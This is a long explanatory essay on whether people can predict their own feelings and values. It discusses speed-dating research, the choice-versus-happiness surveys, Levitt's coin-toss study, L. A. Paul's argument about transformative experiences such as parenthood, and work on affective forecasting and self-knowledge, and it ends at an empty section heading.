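The personal match is the hardest part to predict. In *Is romantic desire predictable?*, Joel, Eastwick and Finkel (2017) had single people answer questions about more than 100 of their traits and preferences, then go on a series of four-minute speed dates. After each date, they rated their interest in the other person. Because everyone met several people, the researchers could separate three kinds of difference. Actor variance is how much people differ in their general desire for their dates (the personal level). Partner variance is how much people differ in how desirable their dates generally find them (item quality). Relationship variance is how much one person's desire for another differs from what these two general tendencies would predict (the personal match).

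Joel and colleagues used random forests, which average many decision trees, to predict each kind of variance from the questionnaires. The models predicted 4 to 18 per cent of the actor variance and 7 to 27 per cent of the partner variance, but none of the relationship variance. They could partly predict who would be popular, but not which of two equally popular men a particular woman would prefer.

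Compatibility may still be real but depend on what happens once two people start talking, or the questionnaires may have left out what matters. Recommenders can predict part of a person's match with a joke because she and thousands of other people have rated other jokes. Two people who have never met have no such record, and Joel and colleagues had to rely on what people said about themselves.

Another woman's rating of a date has the same limitation. It can show that the man is good company, but not that he and the woman about to meet him share an obsession. When the surrogates' ratings in Gilbert's study predicted well, they presumably reflected how much women in general enjoyed each man's company.

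### When private knowledge should win

People should trust their own judgment over a model's prediction when they know a decisive fact that the model lacks. In Meehl's example, an equation predicts that a professor will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the equation. Meehl also thought that clinicians saw such exceptions far too often, and in 1957 he advised them to overrule a formula only when their reason was about as clear as a broken leg. Walsh and Ayton's participants moved away from the patients' average even when they knew nothing about the illness, so they can't have had such a reason.

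Past experience of the same thing is also private knowledge, and it often predicts better than anyone else's report. In the invented example, a woman's rating of her last visit to a restaurant includes her personal level and her match with the place, so it differs from her next rating only by the noise of the two visits. Her typical error would be √(50 + 50) = 10 points. This assumes that neither she nor the restaurant has changed and that she remembers the visit accurately, so a note made at the time would be better than a memory.

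Other people can sometimes predict our reactions better than we can. PsyBlog's *The Impressive Power of a Stranger's Advice* describes an experiment by McConnell and colleagues (2011) in which observers watched people's faces and predicted their pleasure better than the people themselves did. We may have access to our own reactions but overlook them when we make a forecast.

She can often use both her own forecast and other people's reports. Averaging her forecast with the mean of the twenty strangers' reports halves her bias, and the remaining errors partly cancel. Her typical error falls to about 13 points if the two sets of errors are unrelated, or nearer 14 if the noise on the day can't be predicted from either source. Averaging two forecasts with unrelated errors beats using the better one alone unless the worse one's typical error is more than about 1.7 times as large. Averaging helps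 much less when both are wrong in the same direction, as they might be if she had already adjusted her forecast to what her friends told her.

The woman with the job offer could therefore start with people who already drive an hour to the new firm. Walsh and Ayton similarly suggest that applicants hear about employees' well-being as well as the job. She should ask several of these drivers how their mood has changed since they started, which removes some of the difference between cheerful and gloomy people. Ideally, she would ask soon after they have parked. Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* (2010) likewise recommends asking about a cruise when someone has just left the ship. Her sample will leave out everyone who hated the drive enough to resign, so she should expect the answers to be a little too favourable. If headlights give her migraines, she should give her own forecast much more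 weight, because the migraines are close to a broken leg, a fact about her that the other drivers' reports don't reflect.

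## Do people choose what they expect to feel best?

Suppose the drivers tell the woman with the job offer that the journey has made them gloomier, and she believes them but takes the job anyway. She seems to have expected one option to feel better and chosen the other. Expected feelings do affect many choices. *Be optimistic or be cautious?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2022) cites research in which people were less likely to ask for genetic test results if they expected the results to distress them. To find out how often people choose an option they don't expect to feel best, economists have asked them which option they would choose and which they think would make them feel better.

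### Asking about choice and happiness separately

Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, gave hypothetical choices to 2,699 people: patients in a Denver doctor's waiting room, a national sample of American adults, and Cornell students. In one scenario, a job paid $80,000 a year and allowed 7.5 hours of sleep a night, while another paid $140,000 but had unusual hours and allowed only 6. Most respondents said both which option they would choose and which they thought would make them happier or more satisfied with life.

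The two answers agreed 83 per cent of the time on average, but this varied a lot between scenarios. The student figures below exclude those who expected to be equally happy either way.

| Choice between A and B | Same answer to both questions | Happier with A, would choose B | Happier with B, would choose A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple or orange (students) | 95% | 3% | 2% |
| More sleep or more income (patients) | 87% | 12% | 1% |
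| Short commute or low rent (patients) | 84% | 11% | 5% |
| More social or more selective college (students) | 75% | 22% | 3% |
| Following an interest or a practical career (students) | 62% | 35% | 3% |

If the mismatches were only random mistakes, they would go about equally in both directions, as they did with the fruit. In the other rows they mostly went one way. In all seven scenarios that offered more money, people favoured the money more when asked what they would choose than when asked what would make them happier. Some of the gap may come from asking the same person both questions, which can prompt them to look for a difference. The average gap was 7.4 percentage points when separate groups answered the two questions, compared with 10.8 when the same people answered both.

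Benjamin and colleagues also had the students compare the options on eleven other aspects of life, to see what else influenced their choices. They fitted an equation that predicted the strength of a student's choice, on a six-point scale, from all twelve ratings. One extra point of expected happiness raised the predicted choice by 0.46 points. The next largest weights were 0.12 for a sense of purpose, 0.08 each for control over one's life and the happiness of one's family, and 0.06 for social status. These weights are comparable only if students used the rating scales the same way for purpose as for happiness.

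Expected happiness alone explained 38 per cent of the variance in choices, and adding the other eleven aspects raised this only to 41 per cent. The other aspects mattered more in the choice between an interest and a practical career, where they raised the figure from 24 to 37 per cent. Expected happiness predicted this choice less well than the choice of a piece of fruit. In the career scenario, the student's own happiness had a weight of 0.27, family happiness 0.21 and status 0.16.

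Matthew Adler, Paul Dolan and Georgios Kavetsos (2017) asked nearly 13,000 people in Britain and the United States to choose between lives that were high in happiness but low in something else, such as income, health, family or career success, and lives that were the reverse. People mostly chose the happier life. The main exception was health, which many people chose over happiness. Some of them may have doubted that a life in poor health could be happy, since healthy people expect dialysis patients to be much less happy than the patients actually are. If so, they might have chosen health partly because they expected it to make them happier.

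### Ranking hospital residencies

People may answer differently when a choice has consequences. *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?* (Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, 2013) studied a real choice. Final-year medical students in the United States rank the hospital programmes where they would like to do their residency, which is three to seven years of training. The programmes rank the students too, and an algorithm matches them in a way that gives students almost no reason to misstate their preferences. The researchers surveyed 561 students shortly after they had submitted their rankings but before they knew where they would go. The students reported how they had ranked their top four programmes, how happy and how satisfied with life they expected to be at each, and how they rated each on nine features, such as prestige, stress and location.

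The timing matters because the students were forecasting their feelings with the same information they had used to choose. If they had ranked the programmes only by expected happiness, each feature would have had the same relative importance in their choices as in their forecasts. But when choosing, they gave more weight to prestige and how well the programme suited their partner, and less to social life and whether life would seem worthwhile during the residency.

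The students may have been giving up some happiness during the residency to be happier afterwards, so Benjamin and colleagues also combined their forecasts of happiness for four periods covering the rest of their lives. The combined forecasts matched the students' choices no more reliably than answers to a single question about life satisfaction did.

Even so, students often preferred the programme where they expected to be happier. An invented example shows how this can happen even when the weights differ. Suppose prestige and social life each have a weight of 1 in a student's choices, while in her expected happiness prestige has a weight of 1 and social life 1.5. Programme A is 2 points more prestigious than programme B but 1 point worse for social life. A leads by 2 − 1 = 1 on choice and by 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 on happiness, so she chooses the programme where she expects to be happier. If A were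 1.5 points worse for social life, it would still lead by 0.5 on choice but trail by 0.25 on happiness. Choices and expected happiness can therefore agree often even when people are not aiming only for happiness, and they disagree only when the options are close.

### Mistakes or other goals

These results could mean that people want to be happy but pursue happiness poorly. UCLA Anderson Review's *The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index*, which describes this research, also raises the possibility that the choices are not mistakes and that scientists have misunderstood what people want.

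Forecasting errors alone cannot explain the mismatches, because these people already expected to be less happy with the option they chose. They may have made a different mistake. The psychologist Christopher Hsee and colleagues argue that people give too little weight to how an option will feel and too much to considerations that seem rational, such as a salary or some other number, a tendency they call lay rationalism. This would explain why more people picked money in the choice question, though a wish to pay for a child's education would explain it too.

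When asked about their choices, only 7 per cent of the Cornell students said that any mismatches they might have made were mistakes, although 23 per cent thought they would regret them. Some respondents also said which option they would *want* themselves to choose, and in 28 per cent of cases it differed from the one they thought they would choose. Weakness of will may account for some of those cases. But when Benjamin and colleagues analysed the choices people wanted to make instead, happiness still did not fully explain them. These results favour the second reading, although people who overrate salaries because they think it is rational to do so would be unlikely to call that a mistake.

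A better test would correct people's forecasts and then let them choose again. If the woman turned the job down once she knew how the drivers felt, her earlier choice would look like a mistake about how happy the job would make her. If she believed them and still accepted, she would seem to want something other than happiness from the job. Researchers could ask her a year later whether she would make the same choice, but by then she might have talked herself into being glad of it.

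Without a test of this kind, comparing choices with later well-being cannot show whether people made an error or wanted something other than happiness. The title of *Medical residency match applicants undervalue factors that predict stress and burnout* reflects the first reading, since "undervalue" implies an error. But an applicant may know that a famous hospital will exhaust her and still want to train there. The same study found that applicants who got their first choice were the happiest shortly after the results came out. This shows they were pleased to get what they wanted, but they would have been pleased whether they had wanted happiness or prestige.

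### Wanting without liking

Both readings assume that people choose for reasons they could give. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has proposed that some motivation works differently. He distinguishes liking, the pleasure that something gives, from wanting, the urge that the thing or a reminder of it triggers. Usually we want what we like, but Berridge argues that partly separate brain systems produce the two, so one can change without the other. A smoker might then correctly predict that the next cigarette will give him little pleasure and still feel driven to light it.

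Much of the evidence comes from rats, which, like human babies, lick their lips when they taste sugar and gape when they taste something bitter. In experiments from 1989 onwards, Berridge and colleagues destroyed almost all the dopamine, a chemical messenger, in some of the rats' brain circuits. The rats stopped feeding themselves and would have starved without help, but they licked their lips as usual when the researchers put sugar solution in their mouths. Mice bred to have extra dopamine pursued a sweet reward more eagerly than other mice but didn't seem to like it more.

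In a 2020 experiment, Shelley Warlow, Berridge and a colleague even made rats want something painful. They stimulated part of the amygdala whenever a rat approached or touched a rod that gave electric shocks, and the rats kept returning to touch it. This behavior is hard to explain by a forecast of pleasure. However, lip-licking is only a sign of liking, and rats can't report what they expected to feel.

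Experiments on people are less drastic than those on animals, but people can say what they feel. In a small study by Marco Leyton and colleagues, a drink that temporarily lowers dopamine reduced cocaine users' craving but not the euphoria they reported from the drug. It also didn't change how much cocaine they chose to take. In 2010, Ab Litt, Uzma Khan and Baba Shiv found a similar separation between wanting and liking without using drugs. People who had just failed to win a prize would pay more for it than others would, but those who then obtained it were more likely to trade it away.

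Wanting of this kind depends on cues and on the person's state. It could explain why someone buys cigarettes when passing a kiosk, or texts a former partner late at night. It is much less likely to explain how a student ranks hospitals after months of thought, or how someone chooses between two imaginary jobs on a questionnaire. To detect it, researchers would look for cases where a cue makes someone try harder to get something without making them expect to enjoy it more.

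### Letting a coin decide

Surveys can show that people expect to be happier with an option they reject, but not whether they would have been. In *Heads or Tails*, Levitt (2020) tested this by inviting people who could not make up their minds to toss a virtual coin. They chose a question on his website, such as "Should I quit my job?", and the site randomly told them either to make the change, which Levitt calls heads, or to leave things as they were for at least two months. The site recorded about 22,500 usable tosses over a year, and Levitt surveyed people two and six months after their toss.

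People were free to ignore the coin toss. If it had made no difference, about 50 per cent would have followed the result by chance. After two months, 63 per cent of those who replied had followed it. For decisions that outside raters considered important, such as leaving a job or a partner, the figure was only 56 per cent at both two and six months.

People who made an important change were about one point happier after six months than those who did not. But, as with parents and childless people, the two groups differed from the start: those who changed were younger and less often married. The coin avoids this problem, since chance alone decided who got heads. Levitt estimated the effect by dividing one difference by another:

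effect of changing = (happiness after heads − happiness after tails) / (share who changed after heads − share who changed after tails)

In Levitt's study, people facing important decisions who got heads were 11.2 percentage points more likely to have made a change after six months than those who got tails. His results imply that the heads group was also about 0.241 points happier on average. Dividing 0.241 by 0.112 gives a happiness gain of about 2.15 points for people whose decision depended on the coin, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.9 to 3.4. Levitt describes the happiness scale as having seven points in one place and ten in another, but the average score of 6.9 makes sense only on a ten-point scale. He found no clear effect on happiness for important decisions after two months, or for less important decisions, such as whether to dye one's hair, after six months.

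The division also magnifies any error. If being told to change cheered people up by 0.1 points, even when they ignored the advice, that would add 0.1/0.112, or about 0.9 points, to the estimate. The estimate would also be too high if happy people were more likely to answer the survey after heads than after tails. Levitt checked for this using reports from friends and relatives and found no sign of it, but at six months the check covered only 478 people. The friends and relatives also agreed that people who had changed were happier than those who had not, but there were too few reports to confirm that the change was the cause.

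The people in the study were also unusual. They tended to be young, male and highly educated, many were fans of Levitt's *Freakonomics* books and podcast, and all were willing to toss a coin to help them make a decision about their lives. The estimate applies only to people whose choice depended on how the coin landed, roughly one in nine of those with an important decision.

If people choose whatever they expect to make them happiest and forecast without bias, those who can't decide should on average be about equally happy either way, so the result is a puzzle. Levitt concludes that people may be too cautious about major changes. This fits the impact bias, because people who overestimate how miserable a break-up would make them will put it off too long.

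But the result also fits the second reading. A man who expects to be happier without his wife, but has stayed because he promised to, may find the two options equally good when he weighs everything he cares about. If the coin persuades him to leave, he becomes happier but breaks his promise. Levitt reports how likely people thought they were to make the change, but not how happy they expected to be with each option, so we can't tell from his data how many were in this man's position.

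Answers to two other questions give the first reading some support. After two months, people who had made an important change because of the coin toss were more likely to say that their decision was correct and that they would make it again. Someone who had broken a promise to be happier might be less sure. But many of these changes were hard to reverse, so people may have persuaded themselves that they had chosen well.

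In the publisher's press release, *Study finds people are more satisfied after quitting the status quo* (2020), Levitt suggests as a rule of thumb that people who can't decide should choose the change. If he means this for everyone, it goes beyond what he measured. He estimates a gain of 5.2 points six months after leaving a job, but the confidence interval runs from 0.7 to 9.7, and the estimate may not apply to the woman with the job offer. Most of the people it is based on were deciding whether to leave a job that troubled them, whereas she has no complaint about hers and would have a longer drive to the new one.

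## Can we forecast experiences that would change us?

Suppose that the woman with the job offer and her partner are also wondering whether to have a first child. She has driven on a motorway before, but she has never done anything like having a child, and it could change what she cares about. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that nobody can rationally make this choice by imagining what having a child would be like for them. Her argument applies equally to people who stay childless because they imagine they would hate being a parent.

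Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches a person something she could not have learned without it. Tasting durian, a pungent Asian fruit, for the first time is an example. An experience is personally transformative if it changes a person's core preferences, as going to war might. A transformative experience does both, and Paul thinks having a first child is usually one.

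### Why imagining parenthood might fail

The argument goes as follows.

1. To choose rationally, a person estimates how good each possible outcome would be and how likely it is, then takes the option with the highest expected value.
2. In a personal decision such as whether to have a child, much of an outcome's value depends on what it would be like to live through it. Paul calls this subjective value.
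3. The person should work out the subjective value by imagining herself in each outcome. Paul calls this cognitive modelling, though it involves no statistical model.
4. Nobody can imagine what it is like to have a child of their own before they have one.
5. Having a child may also change the preferences by which the person judges her life, and she can't tell beforehand how.
6. She therefore can't work out the subjective value of having a child, or compare it with the value of staying childless.

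Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, supports the fourth step with a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary is a scientist who has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room and learned every scientific fact about colour there. When she leaves and sees something red, she still learns what red looks like. Paul argues that until then, she can't know whether the sight will delight or frighten her, or how strongly. A childless woman is in the same position, and looking after her niece won't help much, because it doesn't involve the physical changes or the attachment that come with a child of her own.

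Paul accepts that the woman might guess correctly how parenthood would feel, but thinks she would have no good grounds for her guess. She also cannot avoid the problem by using a cautious rule, such as choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. She could apply that rule without knowing any probabilities, but she would still have to know how bad each worst outcome would be.

She might try to decide on other grounds, such as her career or her parents' wish for a grandchild. Paul replies that the subjective value of the experience could outweigh all of them. Suppose the other considerations add up to 3 points in favour of a child. If that value could be anywhere from −10 to +10, those 3 points don't settle the matter.

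### Asking people who have done it

The woman could instead find out how other people fared. Paul imagines sorting parents into the lucky, who are better off than they would have been without children, and the unlucky, who are worse off. If the lucky far outnumbered the unlucky, that would be a reason to have a child. The surveys Paul cites give mixed results, but in many of them parents are less satisfied than childless people. These surveys don't show how many parents are lucky, because people who choose to have children may already differ from those who don't. But two of Paul's objections would remain even if researchers knew the exact proportions.

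One difficulty is that the proportions don't tell the woman which group she would join. She could pay more attention to parents who resemble her, but Paul says nobody knows which resemblances matter. A friend may share her job and sense of humour but differ from her in whatever makes people take to parenthood. The survey models that Oparina and colleagues tested don't solve this. Even with hundreds of facts about each person, they explained at most about a third of the variance in life satisfaction.

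Paul's other objection is that people who defer to data give up authenticity, even if they choose rationally. She imagines Sally, who has always thought that a child would make her happy but decides against having one because the statistics are discouraging. Paul finds this bizarre because Sally's own feelings about children play no part in her decision. On Paul's account, an authentic choice is based on what the person herself imagines each possible life would be like.

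Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, see nothing bizarre in Sally's decision. They think she has simply changed her mind about what would make her happy. They say a decision can be first-personal because the person imagines the outcome from the inside or because she aims to satisfy her own desires. They see a connection between authenticity and only the second of these, and Sally can satisfy her own desires using other people's evidence.

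Dougherty and colleagues' main example is a fairground attraction called the Mystery Closet. It offers an experience that almost nobody has had before, entry is free, and all of the thousands of customers say they greatly valued it. It would clearly be rational to go in, even though a newcomer can't imagine what will happen. They report that Paul agrees about this case but thinks the problem returns when reactions vary widely, as they do with parenthood.

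Paul also allows some deference to science. According to Villiger's (2024) review of the debate that followed *Transformative Experience*, Paul accepts in the book that a person can rationally and authentically refuse heroin without imagining its effects, because science predicts very accurately that it would be bad for her in the long run. Paul and her critics therefore disagree about how reliable outside evidence has to be before a person can use it in place of her own imagination. Current predictions about parenthood would not meet Paul's standard.

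### Choosing with mixed evidence

Her critics set a lower standard, because expected-value reasoning is meant for people who don't know what will happen. Suppose the woman finds good evidence that, among people like her, a first child raises life satisfaction by 2 points for 60 per cent and lowers it by 2.5 points for the rest. The expected change is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2.5 = +0.2 points. She still doesn't know what having a child is like or which group she would be in, but she has a reason to favour having one.

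Dougherty and colleagues think Paul's examples seem persuasive because they combine two kinds of ignorance. A childless woman doesn't know what it is like to feel joy at the sight of her own newborn. She also doesn't know whether she would feel joy or fall into postnatal depression. The second is ordinary uncertainty, which probabilities can represent. Not knowing what the joy is like matters less than it seems to, because she can know that the joy would be good and the depression bad without having felt either.

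She can learn this from what parents say, from watching them, and from similar experiences of her own. A nursery teacher who loves spending all day with small children and doesn't mind the mess has some evidence about how much he would like being a father. That evidence is far from complete, but it is enough for him to judge that he would probably enjoy fatherhood more than someone who finds children tiresome.

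Dougherty and colleagues also point out that, by Paul's original argument, hardly any decision would be rational, because almost every decision carries some chance of a new experience. Someone who accepts a first date, for example, has a small chance of ending up a parent. If she can't put a value on parenthood, she can't work out the expected value of the date either. Paul later narrowed her argument to choices with high stakes.

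The evidence about parenthood is much less precise than the 60 per cent in the example. With the same gains and losses, having a child has the higher expected value only if more than about 56 per cent of people like the woman gain from it. If she can say only that the share is probably between 45 and 65 per cent, comparing expected values won't settle her choice. Dougherty and colleagues admit that such cases are hard, but deny that transformation makes them hard. In an example they borrow from the philosopher Adam Elga, a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag, and it is just as hard to say how likely the next object is to be toothpaste.

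In *Epistemic Transformation and Rational Choice* (2017), Krister Bykvist and Orri Stefánsson question how much the feel of an experience has to matter. They call a person a "texture fetishist" if an outcome's value to her depends very largely on what it is like to experience. They argue that people who aren't texture fetishists can often decide on other grounds. Villiger sides with Paul and holds that the unknown subjective value could always outweigh everything else. But other people's reports can narrow the range of values the experience might have. If they gave the woman good reason to think the experience would be worth between −2 and +2 points, instead of between −10 and +10, the 3 points from her other reasons would be enough to settle her choice.

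### When the chooser's preferences change

Reports from parents are less helpful with the fifth step of Paul's argument, which concerns changing preferences. Suppose the woman now rates a life with a child at 4 out of 10 and a childless life at 7. If she became a parent, she would care about different things and rate her life with a child at 9. If she stayed childless, she would still rate her life at 7. Her ratings conflict even if she knows exactly how each life would turn out.

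Standard decision theory counts only her present preferences, so she should stay childless, however glad she would have been to have a child. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes to count the preferences of her past, present and future selves. If we leave out her past self for simplicity, the calculation is

value of an option = (1 − w) × rating by her present self + w × rating by her later self

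where w, between 0 and 1, is the weight she gives to her later self. A childless life scores 7 whatever the weight. A life with a child scores 4(1 − w) + 9w, or 4 + 5w, which is higher than 7 only if w is above 0.6.

The calculation shows what the choice depends on, but the woman still has to decide how much weight to give her later self. She also has to assume that a 9 from a devoted mother means the same as a 9 from her present self. An entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science compares this with dividing resources between people without being able to look into their minds.

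It would be odd to count only the later self's preferences, because people would then have reason to accept any change that would make them glad of it afterwards, however much it appals them now. Paul's book gives the example of a vegetarian neighbour who becomes a vampire after being bitten against her will and now loves being one.

### Choosing in order to find out

Paul's own solution is for the woman to ask whether she wants to discover what being a parent is like and who she would become. She may know this even though she can't know whether she would enjoy being a parent. Paul calls the value of such a discovery revelatory value. A traveller might try durian for this reason, and her choice would make sense even if she found the fruit disgusting.

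This solution has won few supporters. Villiger describes three common objections. First, if the unknown subjective value of parenthood can outweigh the woman's career and her parents' wishes, it should be able to outweigh her curiosity too. Second, it is unclear whether revelatory value depends on the experience itself. If it does, she can't know it in advance, and if it doesn't, it is just another consideration like her career. Third, curiosity doesn't help someone choose between two transformative options, such as having a child and joining a monastery, if she is curious about both.

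Bykvist (2019), in *Paul's Reconfiguration of Decision-problems in the Light of Transformative Experiences*, sees some truth in Paul's approach for a narrow range of cases, such as trying a new taste when it is safe. Having a child is different because it creates another person, and a parent's curiosity seems a poor reason to do that. *Choosing to be changed* likewise argues that revelation can't be the only basis for such decisions, because it leaves out moral reasons and the person's practical identity.

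### A test with forecasting studies

Much of this debate concerns what people can know in principle. In *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting*, Marvin Mathony and Michael Messerli (2022) tried to find out whether people are worse in practice at forecasting transformative experiences than other experiences. They reason that if an event's transformative nature makes it hard to imagine, people should make larger errors when they predict how happy it will leave them. If the errors are no larger, the event's transformative nature isn't causing them.

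They classified the events in the 84 studies from the meta-analysis by Levine and colleagues. An event counted as transformative if it was a new kind of experience for the participants and would change their preferences. A serious disease would qualify, but a football match would not. They excluded many studies, including those that asked about particular emotions instead of happiness in general. The table shows the results for the rest.

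| | Transformative events | Ordinary events |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | 4 | 44 |
| Participants | 926 | 4,104 |
| Average error (g) | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The error, Hedges' g, is the gap between predicted and reported happiness, measured in standard deviations. If ratings on a seven-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.5, an error of 0.7 is about one point. Larger studies had more weight in the averages.

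The two averages did not differ significantly (p = 0.49), but this alone doesn't show that they are the same, because a test with too little data will often miss a real difference. Mathony and Messerli therefore also ran an equivalence test. In such a test, researchers first decide on the smallest difference that would matter, then run two tests to rule out a difference that large in either direction. If both succeed, they can conclude that any difference is too small to matter.

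Researchers had not agreed on how large a difference in forecasting error has to be to matter, so Mathony and Messerli set the limit at 0.24, the smallest effect they found that psychologists had treated as clinically relevant. This limit is relative to the spread of the errors and equals a difference of about 0.10 in g. The 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference between transformative and ordinary events ran from −0.03 to 0.012, well within the limit. Mathony and Messerli conclude that people forecast both kinds of event equally badly, and that Paul's main argument is mistaken if their study measured the right things.

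### Can four studies bear the conclusion?

The interval is surprisingly narrow for a comparison that includes only four studies of transformative events. It is narrow because the analysis treats participants as the independent observations. This gives it 2,367 degrees of freedom (roughly, the number of independent pieces of information), but a comparison of 48 average errors can have at most 46. Adding participants to a study of one illness makes the estimated error for that illness more precise, but adds no information about other transformative events.

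A rough calculation from the published figures, counting studies instead of participants, gives an interval of about a third of a standard deviation in either direction, which is much wider than the limit. The averages are still almost identical, but transformative events in general could be noticeably harder or easier to forecast than ordinary ones.

Mathony and Messerli also used absolute effect sizes, ignoring whether each study found an overestimate or an underestimate, so that errors in opposite directions would not cancel out across studies. But this hides any difference in direction. It also inflates the average, because even a study of people who forecast perfectly on average will usually show some error by chance.

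Ignoring the sign of each study's average error doesn't stop individual errors from cancelling out within the study, as they mostly did when people forecast how much they would enjoy their meals. Paul's argument is about whether one person can tell how having a child would affect her, and averages can't settle that. In most forecasting studies, one group makes the predictions and another reports the experience, so nobody could check the individual forecasts.

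Happiness ratings may also not measure what Paul means by subjective value. Mathony and Messerli reply that she repeatedly links the two, as when she uses surveys of parents' well-being as evidence about the value of having children. They claim only that a higher rating reflects a better outcome, not that pleasure is all that matters. They accept that an experience can have revelatory value even if it makes someone less happy. But they point out that Paul introduced this value to solve the problem of imagining the future, and they are asking whether that problem exists. Their reply seems fair, though a happiness rating still can't show whether the woman's present or future preferences should guide her choice.

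The participants may also have relied on general beliefs without imagining the event at all. Mathony and Messerli think it more likely that people answer a question about how they will feel by imagining the event from their own point of view, but they admit they have no data to rule out the alternative.

Mathony and Messerli say they don't need to take sides in the dispute over the impact bias, since they only compare one set of errors with another. But they kept studies of general happiness, in which Levine and colleagues think people often misread the question. If much of the 0.7 in both groups comes from misreading, we can learn little from the similarity about how well people imagine either kind of event.

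Even if the result is right, it offers little comfort to the woman considering having a child. On a poster about the same analysis, Mathony and Messerli suggest that the same biases distort both kinds of forecast, and that past experience doesn't help much when people remember it inaccurately. Parenthood would then not be unusually hard to forecast, but only because people are also poor at predicting how they will feel about familiar things.

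In a better test, researchers would follow the same couples for years. They could ask each person to predict their own happiness before a first child and again before a second, then compare the forecasts with how happy that person turned out to be. If Paul is right, the second forecast should be much more accurate, because the parents then know what having a child is like. But people who were miserable after their first child may decide not to have another, which could bias the comparison.

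## Do we learn what we value by predicting our feelings?

A mother who is thinking about a second child knows what having a child is like, but she may not know whether she values having another. To value something here means to care about it for its own sake and not only for what it brings. If she tries to find out by imagining how she would feel with a second baby, she is relying on some connection between her feelings and her values.

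People say that values are grounded in feelings, which can mean three things. The causal claim is that feelings lead people to hold their values. A boy who loves fishing trips with his grandfather may grow up to value rivers. The evidential claim is that people can tell from their feelings what they value. A violinist who feels relieved when her orchestra cancels a concert may realise that she no longer cares about playing in it. The constitutive claim is that feelings make things valuable, so that a river would be worth protecting only because someone enjoys it or would suffer without it.

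Someone can accept the causal and evidential claims but reject the constitutive one. The boy's pleasure may have led him to value rivers, and may be evidence that he does, even if he thinks rivers would matter with nobody there to enjoy them. The constitutive claim is closely related to hedonism and needs separate arguments.

### Does valuing include feeling?

How much feelings can reveal about a person's values depends partly on what valuing is. *Valuing ice cream sandwiches* surveys philosophers' answers. Some hold that to value a thing is to judge it good, while others think people can value a thing without judging it valuable. The paper favours a mixed view, on which valuing a thing involves judging it good, being motivated to pursue it, and feeling a range of emotions about it.

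Samuel Scheffler, who holds a view of this kind, calls valuing "a distinctive fusion of reason and emotion". Craciun (2024), in *What is the role of affective forecasting in knowing what we value?*, describes how Jeffrey Seidman combines the two. Seidman argues that valuing something is simply caring about it, in a sense he adapts from Agnieszka Jaworska. She describes caring as a pattern of linked emotions, such as joy when the thing does well, fear when it is in danger and grief when it is gone. A pattern of emotions isn't enough, because a father's humming may reliably irritate a son who doesn't care about it. Jaworska therefore adds that the person must see the thing as important, and Seidman takes this to mean that the person tends to treat facts about it as reasons. A woman who cares about her garden will be sad if frost kills the beans, and she will also see a forecast of frost as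 a reason to cover them.

T. M. Scanlon leaves emotions out of his account, on which to value something is to take yourself to have reasons for certain positive attitudes towards it and for acting in certain ways. In *Affective Forecasting and Substantial Self-Knowledge*, Tooming and Miyazono (2023) mention a prosecutor in the Korean television series *Stranger* as a possible example of diligence without feeling. He can't feel emotions but is wholly committed to solving his cases. On Scanlon's account he could also value justice, because he sees reasons to pursue it. On Scheffler's or Seidman's he couldn't, or at least not fully. That seems unfair to the prosecutor, but their mixed accounts do better with a man who says that his friend matters to him and feels nothing when the friend dies.

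Craciun points out that feelings could be evidence of values even if Scanlon is right. Perhaps we can tell that other people are in pain only from their behaviour, although pain isn't behaviour. A person's feelings might likewise be her best guide to what she takes to be a reason. Svavarsdóttir (2020) argues in *Emotional Reactions and Ascriptions of Value* that we standardly identify what is valuable for its own sake in a similar way, by getting clear about what the thing is like and then seeing whether we respond to it with emotion and motivation.

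### Katherine's second child

Tooming and Miyazono go further and argue that people need affective forecasting to know what they value. Their main example comes from the philosopher Krista Lawlor. Katherine is looking at her son in his crib when the words "Have another" come into her head. She starts to notice other signs, such as how long she lingers over his outgrown clothes, and what may be envy when an acquaintance announces a pregnancy. A wish for another child would explain all of these, and the idea seems to fit when she tries it out. Lawlor thinks Katherine can learn what she wants this way.

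Tooming and Miyazono continue the story. Katherine also asks whether she *values* having another child, and concludes that she does. She then has a baby girl and feels disappointed and torn, sometimes muttering that this wasn't what she wanted. Tooming and Miyazono infer that she valued having another child only superficially, or never valued it.

1. Valuing something involves a disposition to feel certain emotions about it in many different circumstances. These emotions must have the right valence, be strong enough and last long enough. Someone who values a friend will grieve when he dies, and for longer than an afternoon, unless she has an excuse such as extreme pressure of her own.
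2. To know that she values something, a person has to know how she would feel in those circumstances.
3. Many of them haven't happened, so she has to predict her feelings.
4. People predict the strength and duration of their feelings badly.
5. People therefore often fail to know what they value.

They want to explain why it is harder to know that you are generous, or that you aren't a racist, than to know that you believe it is raining. The philosopher Quassim Cassam calls the harder kind substantial self-knowledge and the easier kind trivial.

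The fourth step is weaker than it looks, because people clearly overestimate how much an event will change their general mood, but Katherine needs to know how she will feel about the child. Tooming and Miyazono acknowledge this difference. They also cite a 2019 study by Heather Lench and colleagues that supports Lench's preliminary finding that people predict a feeling's intensity better than its frequency. The case that people mispredict their feelings therefore rests mainly on how long the feelings last and how often they occur.

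People can also be very wrong about how something will feel and still be right that they value it. Suppose valuing a second child requires joy of at least 4 out of 10 on a typical day. If Katherine predicts 9 and would feel 6, she is badly wrong about her joy but right that she values having the child. The same three-point error would mislead her about her values only if it crossed the threshold, as when she predicts 6 and would feel 3. Tooming and Miyazono admit that the conditions on enjoying a friend's company are fairly lax, so people may be right about what they value more often than they are right about how it will feel.

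### Is the forecast doing any work?

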